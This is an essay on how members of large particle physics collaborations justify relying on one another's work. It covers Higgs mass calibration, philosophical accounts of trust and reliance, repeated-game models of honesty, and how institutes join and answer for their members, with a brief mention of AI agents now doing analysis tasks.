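# Membership, authorship duties and reputation as grounds of trust in large scientific collaborations

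## How large collaborations work and why their members must rely on one another

In particle physics, a collaboration is an organisation of many universities and laboratories that builds an experiment, runs it for decades and publishes the results under one list of authors. Two of the largest, ATLAS and CMS, work at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva that collides beams of protons. Each has a detector, a building-sized machine that surrounds a collision point and detects the particles that fly out. In 2012 the two collaborations discovered the Higgs boson, and they have been measuring its properties ever since.

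No single member checks such a measurement in full. Each relies on colleagues they may never meet, acting on the assumption that those colleagues were able to do their part of the work and tried to do it properly.

### Members, institutes and governing bodies

ATLAS has over 6,000 active members, more than 2,500 of them authors, according to *ATLAS Qualification Interface Refactoring Strategy* (2025), which describes the software that tracks who has qualified as an author. According to the ATLAS Collaboration's *ATLAS Composition* (2024), the members came from 185 institutions in 42 countries, and about 1,200 were doctoral students. The CMS Collaboration reports a similar size, with over 6,000 people from 286 institutes in more than 60 countries.

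People join through an institute, which is a university or laboratory group within the collaboration, and its team leader answers for them. The CMS Collaboration explains to prospective members that a constitution sets out institutes' rights and duties, and that the agencies funding them sign memoranda to that effect. Institutes with full membership have seats on the collaboration board, the highest decision-making body, which settles major issues by vote. The ATLAS board elects a spokesperson every two years, for at most two terms. According to the ATLAS Collaboration's *The Collaboration*, the spokesperson has overall responsibility for day-to-day organisation, with help from deputies and from coordinators for technical matters, resources and upgrades.

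A spokesperson has much less control over members than the head of a company with 6,000 staff would have. Raynaud (2016), in *Collaborative Networks in Particle Physics*, examined the author lists of the 2012 discovery papers and found that CERN's physicists made up only 5% of the two collaborations. Nearly all the others worked for other employers.

Members do the physics in working groups, one for the Higgs boson, one for the top quark and so on, each with conveners who coordinate its analyses. In 2011 the CMS Collaboration described how a paper moves through these groups. Someone with an idea presents it to the conveners, and if they accept it, the topic goes into a database that any member can consult. Later a review committee, typically of three people, examines the work. Members question the analysts at an approval talk, and all signatories get the draft for comment before it goes to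 a journal.

The author list is the standing list of members who sign the collaboration's papers, usually in alphabetical order. They sign a paper whether or not they worked on the analysis. A typical CMS paper has about 2,100 signatures, according to the CMS Collaboration (2022). The list is much shorter than the membership, because many engineers, technicians and students are not on it and newcomers must first qualify. An outsider can also learn very little from it. As Raynaud points out, the alphabetical order gives an impression of one undifferentiated mass, although an organisation of this size divides its labour finely.

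Much of that labour is service work, such as shifts, calibration and software, which keeps the experiment running rather than analysing data for a physics result. ATLAS gives awards for contributions outside physics analysis. The winners listed in the ATLAS Collaboration's *Outstanding achievements of ATLAS members celebrated at CERN* (2026) include two people who found and repaired leaks in the detector's cooling system in April 2025, preventing serious water damage and the loss of several weeks of beam time. Another award went to a team that kept the muon detectors aligned and calibrated.

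### One measurement from detector to result

The mass of the Higgs boson is a good case to follow, because theory does not predict it and somebody has to measure it. The particle decays almost at once, and in a small share of cases it turns into two photons. From the photons' energies E₁ and E₂ and the angle θ between them, an analyst computes the mass m of whatever they came from (with the speed of light set to 1):

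m² = 2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ)

The ATLAS Collaboration's *Measurement of the Higgs boson mass with H → γγ decays* (2023) gives 125.17 GeV, with an uncertainty of 0.14 GeV. (A proton's mass is a little under 1 GeV.) The Higgs mass is calculated from the energies of the two photons, so if both energies are 0.1% too high, the mass is also 0.1% too high. That is an error of 0.125 GeV, nearly all of the stated uncertainty. The analyst therefore needs photon energies that are accurate to better than one part in a thousand, and relies on other people to make them that accurate.

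Before any of that, members have to record the data. Bunches of protons cross inside ATLAS about 30 million times a second. During the 2015 to 2018 run, which supplied the data for this measurement, an automatic selection called the trigger kept about a thousand events a second on average and discarded the rest, which analysts cannot recover. Other members monitored the quality of the recorded data and marked the periods fit for analysis. The mass analysis relies on separate work on the trigger, which it cites, for the finding that the trigger caught close to 100% of the relevant photon pairs.

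The next step is calibration. A photon stops in the calorimeter, a device of lead and liquid argon, where it sets off a shower of particles and produces an electric signal. A separate paper, the ATLAS Collaboration's *Electron and photon energy calibration with the ATLAS detector* (2023), describes a seven-step procedure for converting that signal into an energy. The calibrators first adjust the layers of the calorimeter against one another. They apply an algorithm trained on simulated particles and correct for regions of the detector that respond abnormally. They then set the overall scale with about 57 million decays of the Z boson into an electron and a positron, so that the Z peak in the data is at the same energy as in the simulation. A further correction accounts for the difference in shape between electron and photon showers.

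Only a specialist would think of some of these corrections. The calorimeter deforms under its own weight, which changes the width of the argon gaps and shifts the measured energy by 0.1% to 0.2% in the central part and by up to 1% at the ends. The response of the readout electronics deviates from a straight line by about 0.3%, so the calibrators fitted a separate curve to the deviation for each cell.

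The mass result depends heavily on this work. *Measurement of the Higgs boson mass with H → γγ decays* breaks the uncertainty in the photon energy scale into 67 components, which together contribute 83 MeV (thousandths of a GeV) to a total systematic uncertainty of 90 MeV. Because independent uncertainties add as squares, all the other sources combined come to about 35 MeV. The analyst therefore relies on the calibrators both for the corrections and for an estimate of how wrong those corrections might be. The estimate is easy to overlook, but one that is too optimistic harms the published uncertainty as much as a wrong correction harms the published mass. Stefano Manzoni, convener of the calibration subgroup, said in the ATLAS Collaboration's *ATLAS sets record precision on Higgs boson's mass* (2023) that the techniques took several years to develop.

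Analysts receive all of this through software. Central computing jobs turn raw signals into candidate photons, electrons and muons, then reduce the output to manageable formats. An analysis team takes control of its own work only after these steps. The ATLAS Collaboration's *Software and computing for Run 3 of the ATLAS experiment* (2024) counts about 5.2 million lines of code in some 52,000 files. About 450 people share the central software and computing work, and their effort adds up to 140 full-time posts, so most of them do it part-time. Any member may propose a change to the code, which reviewers and automatic tests check before it enters the official version. Still, reading all the code at one line a second for forty hours a week would take 36 weeks, and the code would change during that time.

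The analyst also needs simulation to interpret a peak in the data, because it shows what peak a Higgs boson of a given mass would produce in this particular detector. For this, the mass analysts used simulated Higgs decays at nine masses between 110 and 140 GeV. ATLAS recorded about 18 billion events from 2015 to 2018, and it generally simulates two to three times as many as it records. One program generates the collision, another tracks the resulting particles through a model of the detector, and a third imitates the electronics. Physicists outside ATLAS wrote several of the collision generators, so the analysts rely on people beyond the collaboration. They also rely on work that members did long ago. The model of the material in the inner detector, which photons must cross before they reach the calorimeter, is based largely on measurements that members made while building that detector,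 some fifteen years or more before the mass result.

The analysis itself started with about 1.2 million selected events, of which the analysts expected some 6,200 to be Higgs bosons. They sorted the events into 14 categories, using criteria such as where in the detector the photons landed, and fitted a peak over a smooth background in all the categories at once. Sorting cut the expected uncertainty by about 17% compared with treating the events as a single group. The analysts can defend this part of the work in detail. The people who ran the trigger or calibrated the calorimeter depend on them for it in turn, because they sign the mass paper too and most of them will not have rerun the fit.

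### Faults that do not show

If a member of the calibration group carried over an old correction without checking that it still held, or reported a cross-check they never ran, the measured Higgs mass would be slightly off. The Higgs peak would still stand out above the background, and the curve would still fit. An outsider could not tell whether the member had been careless or dishonest, and might mistake the result for good work.

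ATLAS guards against this partly through testing. The calibrators checked their energy scale on samples that they had not used to set it, including roughly 300,000 Z decays that also produced a photon. Such tests catch many honest mistakes, but a reader of the paper still has to trust that the calibrators ran them and reported them faithfully. Internal review also helps, although the CMS Collaboration conceded in 2011 that not everyone will look at all of the documentation. It maintained that the scrutiny was still enough to ensure that no paper would fail at a journal. That assurance is weaker than it sounds, because a journal's referees are less familiar with the detector and its software than the internal reviewers are.

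The other detector, CMS, provides a better check because it measures the same mass with different hardware, about 72,000 crystals of lead tungstate. The CMS Collaboration also names calibration as the main challenge. Its paper *A measurement of the Higgs boson mass in the diphoton decay channel* (2026) reports 125.13 GeV with an uncertainty of 0.15 GeV, only 0.04 GeV from the ATLAS value. This is good evidence that neither collaboration has made a gross error. It cannot exclude an error of 0.1 GeV in one of them, because the uncertainty on the difference between the two results is about 0.2 GeV. Nor would a disagreement have shown which step in which measurement had gone wrong. The CMS result also came three years after the ATLAS paper. In November 2026 the CMS Collaboration's *How much does the Higgs boson weigh?* reported a combined result with an uncertainty of 0.088 GeV, the most precise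 from any single experiment. At that precision, a fault too small to matter a few years ago can spoil the result.

An analyst who doubted colleagues' work could in principle redo some of it, but the calibration alone took specialists several years. The analyst would have to become a specialist before repeating it, then start again on the trigger, the software and the simulation. If every member did this, the collaboration would publish almost nothing. Spot checks are worth doing, but they leave most of the work unchecked, so members need some other reason to think that their colleagues' work is sound.

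Collaborations have five arrangements that might give members grounds to trust one another. Newcomers are admitted through an institute that vouches for its people. Members must do service work on the common experiment to earn authorship. Each author signs every paper, and so takes some responsibility for work that others did. Reputation lets colleagues judge a person by what they have done before, and gives that person something to lose. Finally, the collaboration can penalize members who break its rules, with sanctions ranging from a warning to expulsion.

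All five were made for people, but AI systems now do research tasks that members used to do. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent Claude Code archived collider data and a short physics prompt. It carried out every stage of a typical analysis, from selecting events to drafting the paper, and other AI agents did most of the reviewing. In *Agentic AI -- Physicist Collaboration in Experimental Particle Physics* (2026), physicists made the physics decisions and left the code to the agents. In both cases, colleagues who use the results may be relying on a contributor that no institute has admitted and that has no career to lose.

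## What could make relying on a colleague reasonable: self-interest, moral character or evidence of competence

An analyst who uses a colleague's calibration believes that the photon energies are right without having the evidence for it. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether such a belief can be rational, and what would make it so. Some say it is rational when the colleague has too much to lose by cheating. Others appeal to the colleague's honesty, and still others ask only for good evidence that the colleague can do the job and is trying to.

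### Hardwig's argument

Much of this debate responds to Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), whose argument can be applied to the Higgs measurement. A calibrator has good evidence that, say, the energy scale is accurate to one part in a thousand. The analyst lacks that evidence but has good reasons to believe that the calibrator has it, because the calibrator has carried out the long inquiry needed to get it. Hardwig concludes that it is rational for the analyst to believe the claim too.

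He holds to this even when the person relying on someone else could never do the inquiry and would not understand the evidence. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew. He doesn't think people can avoid this reliance by thinking for themselves. Anyone can do that on a few chosen matters, but a person who tried it on everything would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Asking a third expert about the calibrator only adds another person to rely on.

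Hardwig also claims that the analyst's reasons are not evidence for p. He argues that the case for p gets no stronger when the analyst learns that the calibrator has evidence, and that a chain of people citing one another must end with somebody who has looked. The first point is doubtful, because a reliable calibrator's word does make p more probable for someone who has not seen the data. But the second point holds however we define "evidence", since if the calibrator's work is bad, everyone further down the chain has an unsupported belief.

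Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. It reports an experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center on how readily high-energy photons produce charmed particles (short-lived particles containing a charm quark). William Bugg, one of the 99, told Hardwig that building equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data perhaps 50 more. Five groups in different places then went through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events and found 47 that showed charm. One group spent some 60 person-years analyzing about a third of the data. If the others worked at the same rate, the whole experiment took around 280 person-years, or seven forty-year careers. Bugg expected another group to have a considerably better technique within three years.

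Hardwig writes that many of the 99 authors would not know how a given number in the paper came about. So either a person can know a result without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. Hardwig leaves the choice to the reader, though he suspects that the second option will be easier to accept.

A member deciding whether to use a calibration can leave that question open, but needs good reason to believe that the calibrator has good reasons. Hardwig turned to this in a second paper in 1991. Rolin reports in *Trust in Science* that Hardwig held that a trustworthy informant is honest, competent, conscientious and able to judge the limits of their own knowledge. He thought that even competence depends on character, since becoming and remaining an expert takes discipline.

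### Indirect evidence about informants

Philosophers including Jonathan Adler, Elizabeth Fricker and Alvin Goldman have objected that people rarely have as little evidence as Hardwig suggests. As Miller and Freiman summarize the objection in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, a listener who lacks direct evidence for a claim may still have plenty of indirect evidence: other people report the same thing, the informant shows signs of sincerity and competence, and experts of this kind have a record of correct predictions. On this view, the listener's own evidence is enough for knowledge, so Hardwig's dilemma does not arise.

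An analyst at ATLAS has a good deal of evidence that their colleagues are competent. The calibrators published their tests, internal reviewers went through the work, and CMS measured nearly the same Higgs mass with a different detector.

Miller replied in 2015 by comparing two scientists who have exactly the same evidence about their informants. The first scientist's informant has done the work properly, but the second's has announced a discovery based on defective evidence, which Miller says happens often enough. Only the first scientist gains knowledge. Nothing in the scientists' own minds explains the difference, so the informant must hold part of what justifies the first scientist's belief.

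This is a good reply about knowledge, but the objection still holds for reasonableness, because both listeners had the same grounds and were equally entitled to go ahead. A collaboration cannot promise its members that no colleague will let them down. It can at most give them good indirect evidence, and the rival accounts disagree about what that should be evidence of.

### Trust and mere reliance

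They also disagree about whether this attitude is trust. Philosophers commonly distinguish trust from reliance, which is acting on the assumption that someone will do something or that something will work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains the difference with an example from Katherine Hawley. If I count on you to bring lunch when you never committed to it, I am only relying on you. If you did commit to it and don't bring any, I can reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology.

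Annette Baier, whose work in the 1980s shaped the discussion, argued that we can rely on a person's habits or fears, but that trusting them means counting on their goodwill towards us. *The Epistemological Importance of Trust in Science* (Frost-Arnold, 2008) treats obligation as central. On this account, someone who trusts believes that the relationship morally obliges the other person to act as expected, so a failure feels like betrayal.

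Physicists working on an experiment have both attitudes. They rely on the cooling system but don't feel betrayed when it leaks, whereas they may well feel betrayed by a colleague who falsely reported inspecting the pipes.

### Honesty as a repeated game

On the self-interest account, reliance is enough, because a colleague would lose more than they gained by cheating. Blais argued for this in 1987 using the prisoner's dilemma, a game-theory model in which each of two people does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. According to Miller and Freiman, he treated truthful reporting as cooperation and assumed that the game is repeated. The conditions under which repetition discourages cheating are easy to derive.

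Suppose that two researchers exchange results every month, and each can send either a careful report or one that skips the checks. There are four possible payoffs:

- T (temptation) goes to a researcher who sends a careless report and gets a careful one.
- R (reward) goes to each of them if both are careful.
- P (punishment) goes to each of them if both are careless.
- S (the sucker's payoff) goes to a researcher who sends a careful report and gets a careless one.

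The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S, and textbooks often use the values 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the two meet only once, each does better by being careless whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a careful partner and 1 instead of 0 against a careless one. Both then get 1, when they could have had 3 by both being careful.

Repetition can change this. Let d, the discount factor, be the present value of one unit of payoff due next month. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is low for impatient people and for those who may be gone by then. Now suppose that each researcher is careful until the other cheats, and careless for ever after. Staying honest is worth

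R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d)

while cheating brings T once and P in every later month, which is worth

T + dP/(1 − d).

Honesty pays at least as well if R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d). Multiplying by (1 − d) and rearranging gives

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

Permanent retaliation is a harsh rule for colleagues, since it ends a working relationship over one lapse and an honest mistake can look just like a lapse. Blais proposed tit for tat instead: be careful at first, then do whatever the other did last time. Someone facing this rule can cheat once, accept one month of punishment and be back in good standing the month after. That brings T and then S, where honesty would have brought R twice. So honesty pays if R + dR ≥ T + dS, or

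d ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

Tit for tat must also deter a partner who cheats every month. That again requires a d of at least 1/2, so with these payoffs the stricter requirement is 2/3. At d = 0.6, for example, cheating once and then making amends brings 5 over the two months, while honesty brings 3 + 1.8 = 4.8. Tit for tat therefore fails to deter cheating at that value, although permanent retaliation would deter it.

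The victim of a cheat may also have reason not to retaliate. If both colleagues play tit for tat, a single retaliation starts an endless cycle in which each gets 5 one month and 0 the next. A victim with d above 2/3 would do better to overlook the offence and go back to 3 a month. But tit for tat was supposed to keep these same patient people honest, and they have little to fear from cheating if they expect to be forgiven.

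The payoffs are only illustrative, but the formulas suggest what an organisation can change. If automatic tests made it harder to save effort by skipping checks, and so lowered T from 5 to 4, both thresholds would drop to 1/3.

The two-person game is a poor model of a 6,000-person collaboration in one respect. An analyst who suspects that a calibrator was careless can hardly retaliate with a careless analysis, because the paper is also the analyst's own. Any retaliation has to come from other members, through the calibrator's reputation or formal penalties, and how well these deter carelessness depends on how likely someone is to notice it.

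### Moral character

Frost-Arnold (2013), in *Moral trust & scientific collaboration*, argues that self-interest does not account for enough of the cases where scientists rely on one another. Miller and Freiman list three kinds of case it misses. Some requests for information happen only once, so the threat of retaliation cannot deter deception. Some researchers never find out that a colleague has deceived them. Junior scientists may find out but be unable to respond, since a doctoral student who retaliates against a supervisor will probably suffer more than the supervisor does. Yet scientists in all these positions still share their work and use other people's.

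The threat can also defeat its own purpose. As Rolin reports the argument, some scientists take close monitoring as a sign of disrespect and stop trying to meet the expectations of people who don't respect them. Monitoring is also incomplete, because peer reviewers do not audit every stage of the research. Universities and journals can usually discipline people only within their own domain. Hardwig made much the same point in 1991: "There are no 'people-proof' institutions."

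Frost-Arnold's alternative is moral trust, which means relying on a colleague's sense of duty. She stresses that scientists need it when they share work as well as when they receive it, because anyone who shows unpublished work to others depends on them not to steal it. Her 2013 paper draws on mid-twentieth-century industrial laboratories and the exploitation of junior scientists. Her earlier dissertation argues that trust contributed to what fruit fly geneticists achieved early in that century.

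However, junior scientists may share their work because they have no choice, so the fact that they share it does not prove that they are right to. Frost-Arnold answers that they look for evidence of character before they commit themselves, and this seems a sensible way to pick a supervisor. It is much less useful to an ATLAS analyst, who does not pick the calibrators and will never meet most of them. Judgments of character are also open to prejudice. Rolin has argued that sexist bias can cause people to distrust women's results without good reason, and if the bias is systematic, it distorts what the whole field accepts.

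Good character also does not prevent honest mistakes. The calibrator who misjudges how the argon gaps deform may be the most conscientious person in the group. Hardwig did include competence on his list, but a colleague can infer little about someone's skill with a calorimeter from evidence that they are honest.

Researchers' practice is more mixed than either account suggests. Susann Wagenknecht studied research groups and found, according to Rolin, that personal trust is rarely anyone's only reason for accepting a colleague's claim. People also ask questions, judge the answers and compare the claim with what they already know. Wagenknecht calls a researcher's dependence on a colleague "translucent" if the researcher has the expertise to follow the work but took no part in it, and "opaque" if they lack that expertise. A good analyst's dependence on the calibrators is fairly translucent,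 so the analyst can learn a lot from an hour of questions. The same analyst's dependence on whoever designed the readout chips may be opaque, which makes the answers much harder to judge.

Rolin concludes that evidence of character and evidence about institutions supplement each other. This looks right for large experiments, though evidence about institutions seems to matter more there. Karin Knorr-Cetina, who studied the experiments at CERN, found that physicists there came to trust "the experiment", meaning the people, equipment and procedures together, more than they trusted particular colleagues.

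### Default trust and the limits of incentives

Desmond argues in *Incentivizing Replication is Insufficient to Safeguard Default Trust* that better incentives cannot close all the gaps that Frost-Arnold found. He defines default trust as believing what a scientist competent in the field asserts, unless it conflicts with what one already believes. Someone who trusts in this way may suspect a mistake but does not doubt the scientist's intention to tell the truth. Desmond considers this trust a precondition of collaboration, since a member who questioned everything would have to redo the work.

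He then imagines scientists who care only about credit and asks whether rewards for replication, the repeating of studies to see if their results hold, could justify default trust in them. He gives the expected credit for a claim as

C = C↑P(↑) + C↓P(↓) + C↔P(↔) + C₀P(0).

Each P is the probability of an outcome, and each C is the credit it brings. A replication may confirm the claim (↑), refute it (↓) or give no clear answer (↔), or nobody may attempt one (0). Confirmation brings the most credit and refutation the least. A claim earns more credit from an unclear result than if nobody thought it worth testing.

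Rewarding replication makes claims more likely to be tested, so carelessness about important claims becomes riskier. But there will never be enough replicators to test everything, and they sensibly choose claims that matter. If a claim is so minor that almost certainly no one will test it, its author gets the same credit whether it is right or wrong, and has nothing to gain by being careful. The incentive to be careful is also weak when a claim is hard to refute, because a test will probably be inconclusive. Desmond concludes that incentives justify only a qualified trust, in claims that are both highly significant and clearly falsifiable.

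This is a problem for a collaboration that hopes to rely only on its members' desire for credit. Its headline results meet Desmond's conditions, but most of the work behind them does not. The mass of the Higgs boson, for example, is important, and another experiment can measure it, whereas nobody outside ATLAS will try to replicate the correction for one cell of its calorimeter. The collaboration can test such things internally, which raises the chance of exposure, but it has limited time to do so.

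Desmond's argument shows that if default trust is justified, something besides credit must justify it. It does not establish that scientists are honest for moral reasons. One could equally conclude that default trust is often unjustified and that scientists should rely on it less.

### Reliance without trust

Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, takes roughly this view, but defines trust and reliance without reference to betrayal or goodwill. He takes trusting scientists to mean assuming that they have good reasons for what they report. Relying on them requires only the assumption that they can report on the basis of good reasons and are trying to, though their motive may be selfish.

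His example is from baseball. Ty Cobb, one of the best hitters in the history of the game, got a hit in about 37% of his attempts. A manager who put him in the team could not assume that he would get a hit, but could still rely on him because he was able to hit and tried to. Similarly, a lost hiker may follow directions from someone who is not quite sure of them, and ask again at the next opportunity.

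Machery grants that scientists usually trust their collaborators but denies that they must. He considers this fortunate because of cases like one that Rosalind Coleman, a senior scientist, described in 2023. She had stopped reviewing the original data of a postdoctoral researcher in her laboratory after he produced exciting results, and he turned out to be fabricating his results. If science required trust, she would have to give up research or go on trusting against her better judgment. Under the slogan "Rely on, and verify," Machery advises her to rely on colleagues for good reasons and to keep checking their work.

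For Machery, reliance is justified if the grounds for it actually indicate competence and intention. One way to test a credential or procedure is to ask whether careful people pass it more often than careless ones. Suppose a member thinks a newcomer is 80% likely to be careful, or odds of 4 to 1. If 90% of careful people and 30% of careless people pass a trial period, passing it triples the odds to 12 to 1, or about 92%. If 90% of both groups pass, passing doesn't change the odds. Prestige is a doubtful indicator by this standard. Miller and Freiman cite Gloria Origgi's point that nobody is sure how closely marks of reputation, such as publication in well-known journals, track reliability.

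One might object that reliance in this thin sense is too weak for a large experiment. A hiker can ask somebody else, and a manager can accept a batter who fails most of the time, but a measurement needs nearly every part to be sound. If each of the 67 components of the ATLAS photon energy uncertainty independently has a 99% chance of being well founded, the chance that all of them are is 0.99⁶⁷, or about 51%.

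The objection is weaker than that number suggests, because the components are mostly small. If the total of 83 MeV came from 67 equal components added in quadrature, each would be about 10 MeV, and if one were really twice as large, the total would rise only to about 85 MeV. An analyst can therefore doubt that all the components are sound and still reasonably believe the total. This defence fails if the faults have a common cause, such as an error in software that all the calibrators use. A collaboration whose members rely on one another should check for common causes first.

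Verification is the harder problem for Machery, because members rely on one another where they cannot check everything. He himself notes that investigators of scientific frauds found that collaborators had rarely examined the fraudster's data.

Where nobody checks colleagues' work, a member needs grounds for thinking that they are trying, and the obvious candidates are incentives and character. Machery accepts either kind of evidence, provided that it is a genuine indicator, so his account competes with the other two less than it first appears to. He also requires evidence that the person can do the work, which the self-interest account in particular tends to omit. His account is the most useful of the three for judging how a collaboration is organised. However, it requires less of colleagues than moral trust does, and the difference is visible in a case like Coleman's, which she described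 as a betrayal. Reliance in Machery's sense also requires someone who tries, so how far it extends to AI systems remains open.

### Trust and performance in 53 collaborations

*Trust, conflict and performance in scientific collaborations* (Shrum, Chompalov and Genuth, 2001) examined 53 collaborations in physics and related sciences and found no relationship between trust and performance. If trust holds large collaborations together, as many philosophers say, those with more of it might be expected to perform better. Collaborations with more trust did have less conflict. Trust was no higher in projects that had grown out of existing relationships than in other projects.

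The evidence came from an archive that the American Institute of Physics had built over nearly ten years. The National Science Foundation's description of the planned research lists 580 interviews and thousands of pages of documents, covering 56 collaborations. The researchers planned to sort the projects into types by their organisation and technology, then look for the features associated with success, trust and conflict. Their book, *Structures of Scientific Collaboration*, combines the statistics with detailed case histories.

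The measures thus come largely from participants' accounts of their own projects, particularly the measure of performance. Participants were more likely to see a collaboration as successful if it had been unsure of getting its resources than if it had formed under more routine conditions. Perhaps adversity improved the work, or perhaps people think better of a project they had to fight for. Either way, a reputation for success does not establish that the published numbers were right, which is what matters to a member relying on a calibration.

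The study's failure to find a link between trust and performance is also weaker evidence than it sounds. With 53 cases, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The archive is also unlikely to include projects that fell apart before they started, whether from lack of trust or for some other reason, so all 53 may have had enough trust that more would have made little difference. Trust may prevent conflict, but conflict also destroys trust, and a comparison between projects cannot separate the two effects.

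It is also uncertain how well the averages describe particle physics. The institute's interviews covered many fields, and the third phase alone included ground-based astronomy, materials science and medical physics, according to the American Institute of Physics' *AIP Study of Multi-Institutional Collaborations*. In *The organization of scientific collaborations*, Chompalov, Genuth and Shrum (2002) later warned against generalising from particle physics to other fields, and the same caution applies to generalising from other fields to particle physics.

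Even so, the finding about existing relationships is a difficulty for the moral account. If trust came mainly from knowing colleagues' characters, projects among old acquaintances should have had more of it. Shrum and colleagues think that how a project organises contact between its teams matters more than trust for understanding large collaborations. A bureaucratic structure can divide the work so thoroughly that it resembles non-collaborative work. Each team delivers its part to the others on agreed terms. An analyst who receives a calibration has to judge both the calibration and the team that produced it, while someone closer to that team has to judge its members.

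## Joining through an institute that answers for its members

People normally join a large collaboration through an institute. An analyst who uses a stranger's calibration therefore knows that somebody accepted this person into a group, and that the collaboration examined the group before admitting it.

Large collaborations have little choice but to admit people through institutes, because a board can look into the institutes, while no member can get to know a thousand new colleagues. LHCb, another experiment at the LHC, makes precise measurements of how heavy particles decay. In June 2026 it was about to pass 2,000 members, roughly twice as many as 15 years before, according to LHCb (2026).

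### From first contact to presentation

An institute that wants to join ATLAS usually works with it for about a year before applying. ATLAS's *Collaboration membership* recommends finding an existing member institute to act as host during that time. The group then submits an expression of interest describing its staff, expertise and planned contribution. The group must have permanent staff and typically more than one faculty member. It also needs a supporting statement from whoever leads the part of the experiment it wants to work on.

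A group applying to CMS first sends the spokesperson a letter of intent. According to CMS, the management board considers where the group would fit in, and then an engagement office and the people who run each part of the detector look for suitable tasks. At LHCb, a standing committee reviews the applicant's interests, expertise, resources and promised share of the common work. The committee also monitors whether institutes keep such promises after they join.

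The applicant must also show that it can pay. At CMS, the institute's director has to confirm in a letter that the institute understands and will meet its financial and practical obligations. ATLAS charges an entry contribution, part of which can be made in software or other technical work, and then about 10,000 Swiss francs a year for each author with a doctorate. It doesn't charge for students, so a group of two professors, two postdoctoral researchers and four doctoral students would owe about 40,000 francs a year. Smaller experiments also charge for entry. According to *How to join NA61* (2025), a new institute in NA61/SHINE, another CERN experiment, owes three annual contributions of 15,000 francs or one person-year of service work.

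The team leader then presents the group to the collaboration board, and board members can ask questions. Neither ATLAS nor CMS votes at that meeting. ATLAS waits at least until the next one, about four months later, which gives representatives time to ask colleagues what the group is like to work with.

A group's past work can matter a lot at this stage. A team from Slovenia became a full member of LHCb in March 2026. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *Full membership in the LHCb collaboration* (2026) describes the membership as recognition of the team's record on two earlier experiments, Belle and Belle II, and of its expertise in detectors that identify particles. This is the group's own account, but a member relying on the group's work would want this kind of evidence of competence.

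### Three ways to count the votes

Under LHCb's constitution (2024), an institute can join only if two thirds of all voting members support it. The bylaws of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration (2024), whose members work with gravitational-wave detectors, require two thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions.

CMS has changed how it votes on applicants. Under its constitution of October 2015, those present voted by secret ballot, the option with the most votes won, and nobody could vote by e-mail. CMS has since revised the constitution, including in version 6.2 of July 2019. The board now votes electronically, soon after the meeting that follows the presentation. The current instructions for applicants do not give a threshold, so it is unclear whether a simple majority is still enough.

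The differences matter most when many representatives are absent or abstain. If a board has 90 voting members, of whom 63 take part and 12 of those abstain, 51 votes are cast for or against. A simple majority is 26 votes, and the LIGO rule requires 34. The LHCb rule requires 60, so the applicant would fail even if all 51 were in favour.

An applicant to LHCb therefore needs active support from most of the collaboration. It is harder to judge whether that support is a good sign of careful work. Representatives may vote for a group because it brings money or offers to do a job nobody else wants. Managers negotiate with applicants for months before any vote, so the weakest probably drop out beforehand, and any screening happens mostly in those negotiations.

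### What the institute signs

A new member's commitments go into a memorandum of understanding. Wells (2022) explains in *Organization and governance of the large LHC experimental collaborations* that the legally binding basis for taking part in a CERN experiment is a separate document, the General Conditions. The memoranda cover who is responsible for building, operating and eventually dismantling the apparatus. CERN's research director signs for the laboratory, and at LHCb the national funding agency or the university signs for the other side. The head of the institute at LHCb also signs an addendum describing the group's first personnel and expected scientific contribution.

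An institute that joins CMS late has limited room to bargain. Under the *MoU for M&O* (2002), the collaboration's memorandum for maintenance and operation, it accepts the agreements already in force and negotiates its own contribution. The Resources Review Board, where the funding agencies meet, must then endorse the result.

LIGO makes more use of its memoranda. A group drafts one before the vote on its admission, then updates the attachments every year and reports on what it did to meet the previous year's promises. A panel reviews the report. If the memorandum stays unsigned for two cycles in a row because the group has not performed, the group's membership expires. The annual review gives members current evidence about the group, since they can learn little about the people in it today from an admission vote held twenty years ago.

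LIGO groups also state how much work each member will do. The measure is

contribution = (research hours per week × share of them spent on LIGO) / 35,

where 35 hours is a full working week. Someone who does 28 hours of research a week and spends half of them on LIGO counts as 28 × 0.5 / 35 = 0.4. A reviewer can compare such a figure with what the group delivered, although hours reveal nothing about whether the work was careful.

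### The team leader's part

Once an institute has joined LHCb, the institute's leader decides which individuals to admit and must tell the secretariat when people leave. A CMS team leader keeps the group's entries in the membership database up to date, divides the group's service work among its members and makes sure that each of them knows the rules. In LIGO, a group's principal investigator takes "ultimate responsibility" for how well the group meets its commitments. LIGO also votes on new senior members, meaning people who independently run their own line of research. Each candidate must give a presentation to the Council and win two thirds of the ballots.

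The team leader is also the first person the collaboration turns to when a member breaks the rules. Under the 2015 constitution, the CMS spokesperson takes a serious violation to the leader of the member's group, who "will be expected to take appropriate action". The matter goes to the collaboration board, which can ultimately expel an institute, only if the group leader does not settle it quickly. The CMS code of conduct refers to the same procedure. Starting with the group leader makes sense because the spokesperson cannot reassign a doctoral student in another country, but the student's own institute can.

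The arrangement gives an analyst elsewhere in the collaboration a known person to ask whether a newcomer is competent and how much supervision they get. The analyst can also find out about a member's institute much more easily than about the member.

The other benefit is that the institute has a long future in the collaboration and therefore something to lose. In the repeated game between two researchers, honesty was worthwhile only for those who cared enough about later rounds. A student who leaves physics next month may not care about them at all, but the institute has paid to enter and wants colleagues to welcome its next students, so it has a reason to check the student's work even if the student has none.

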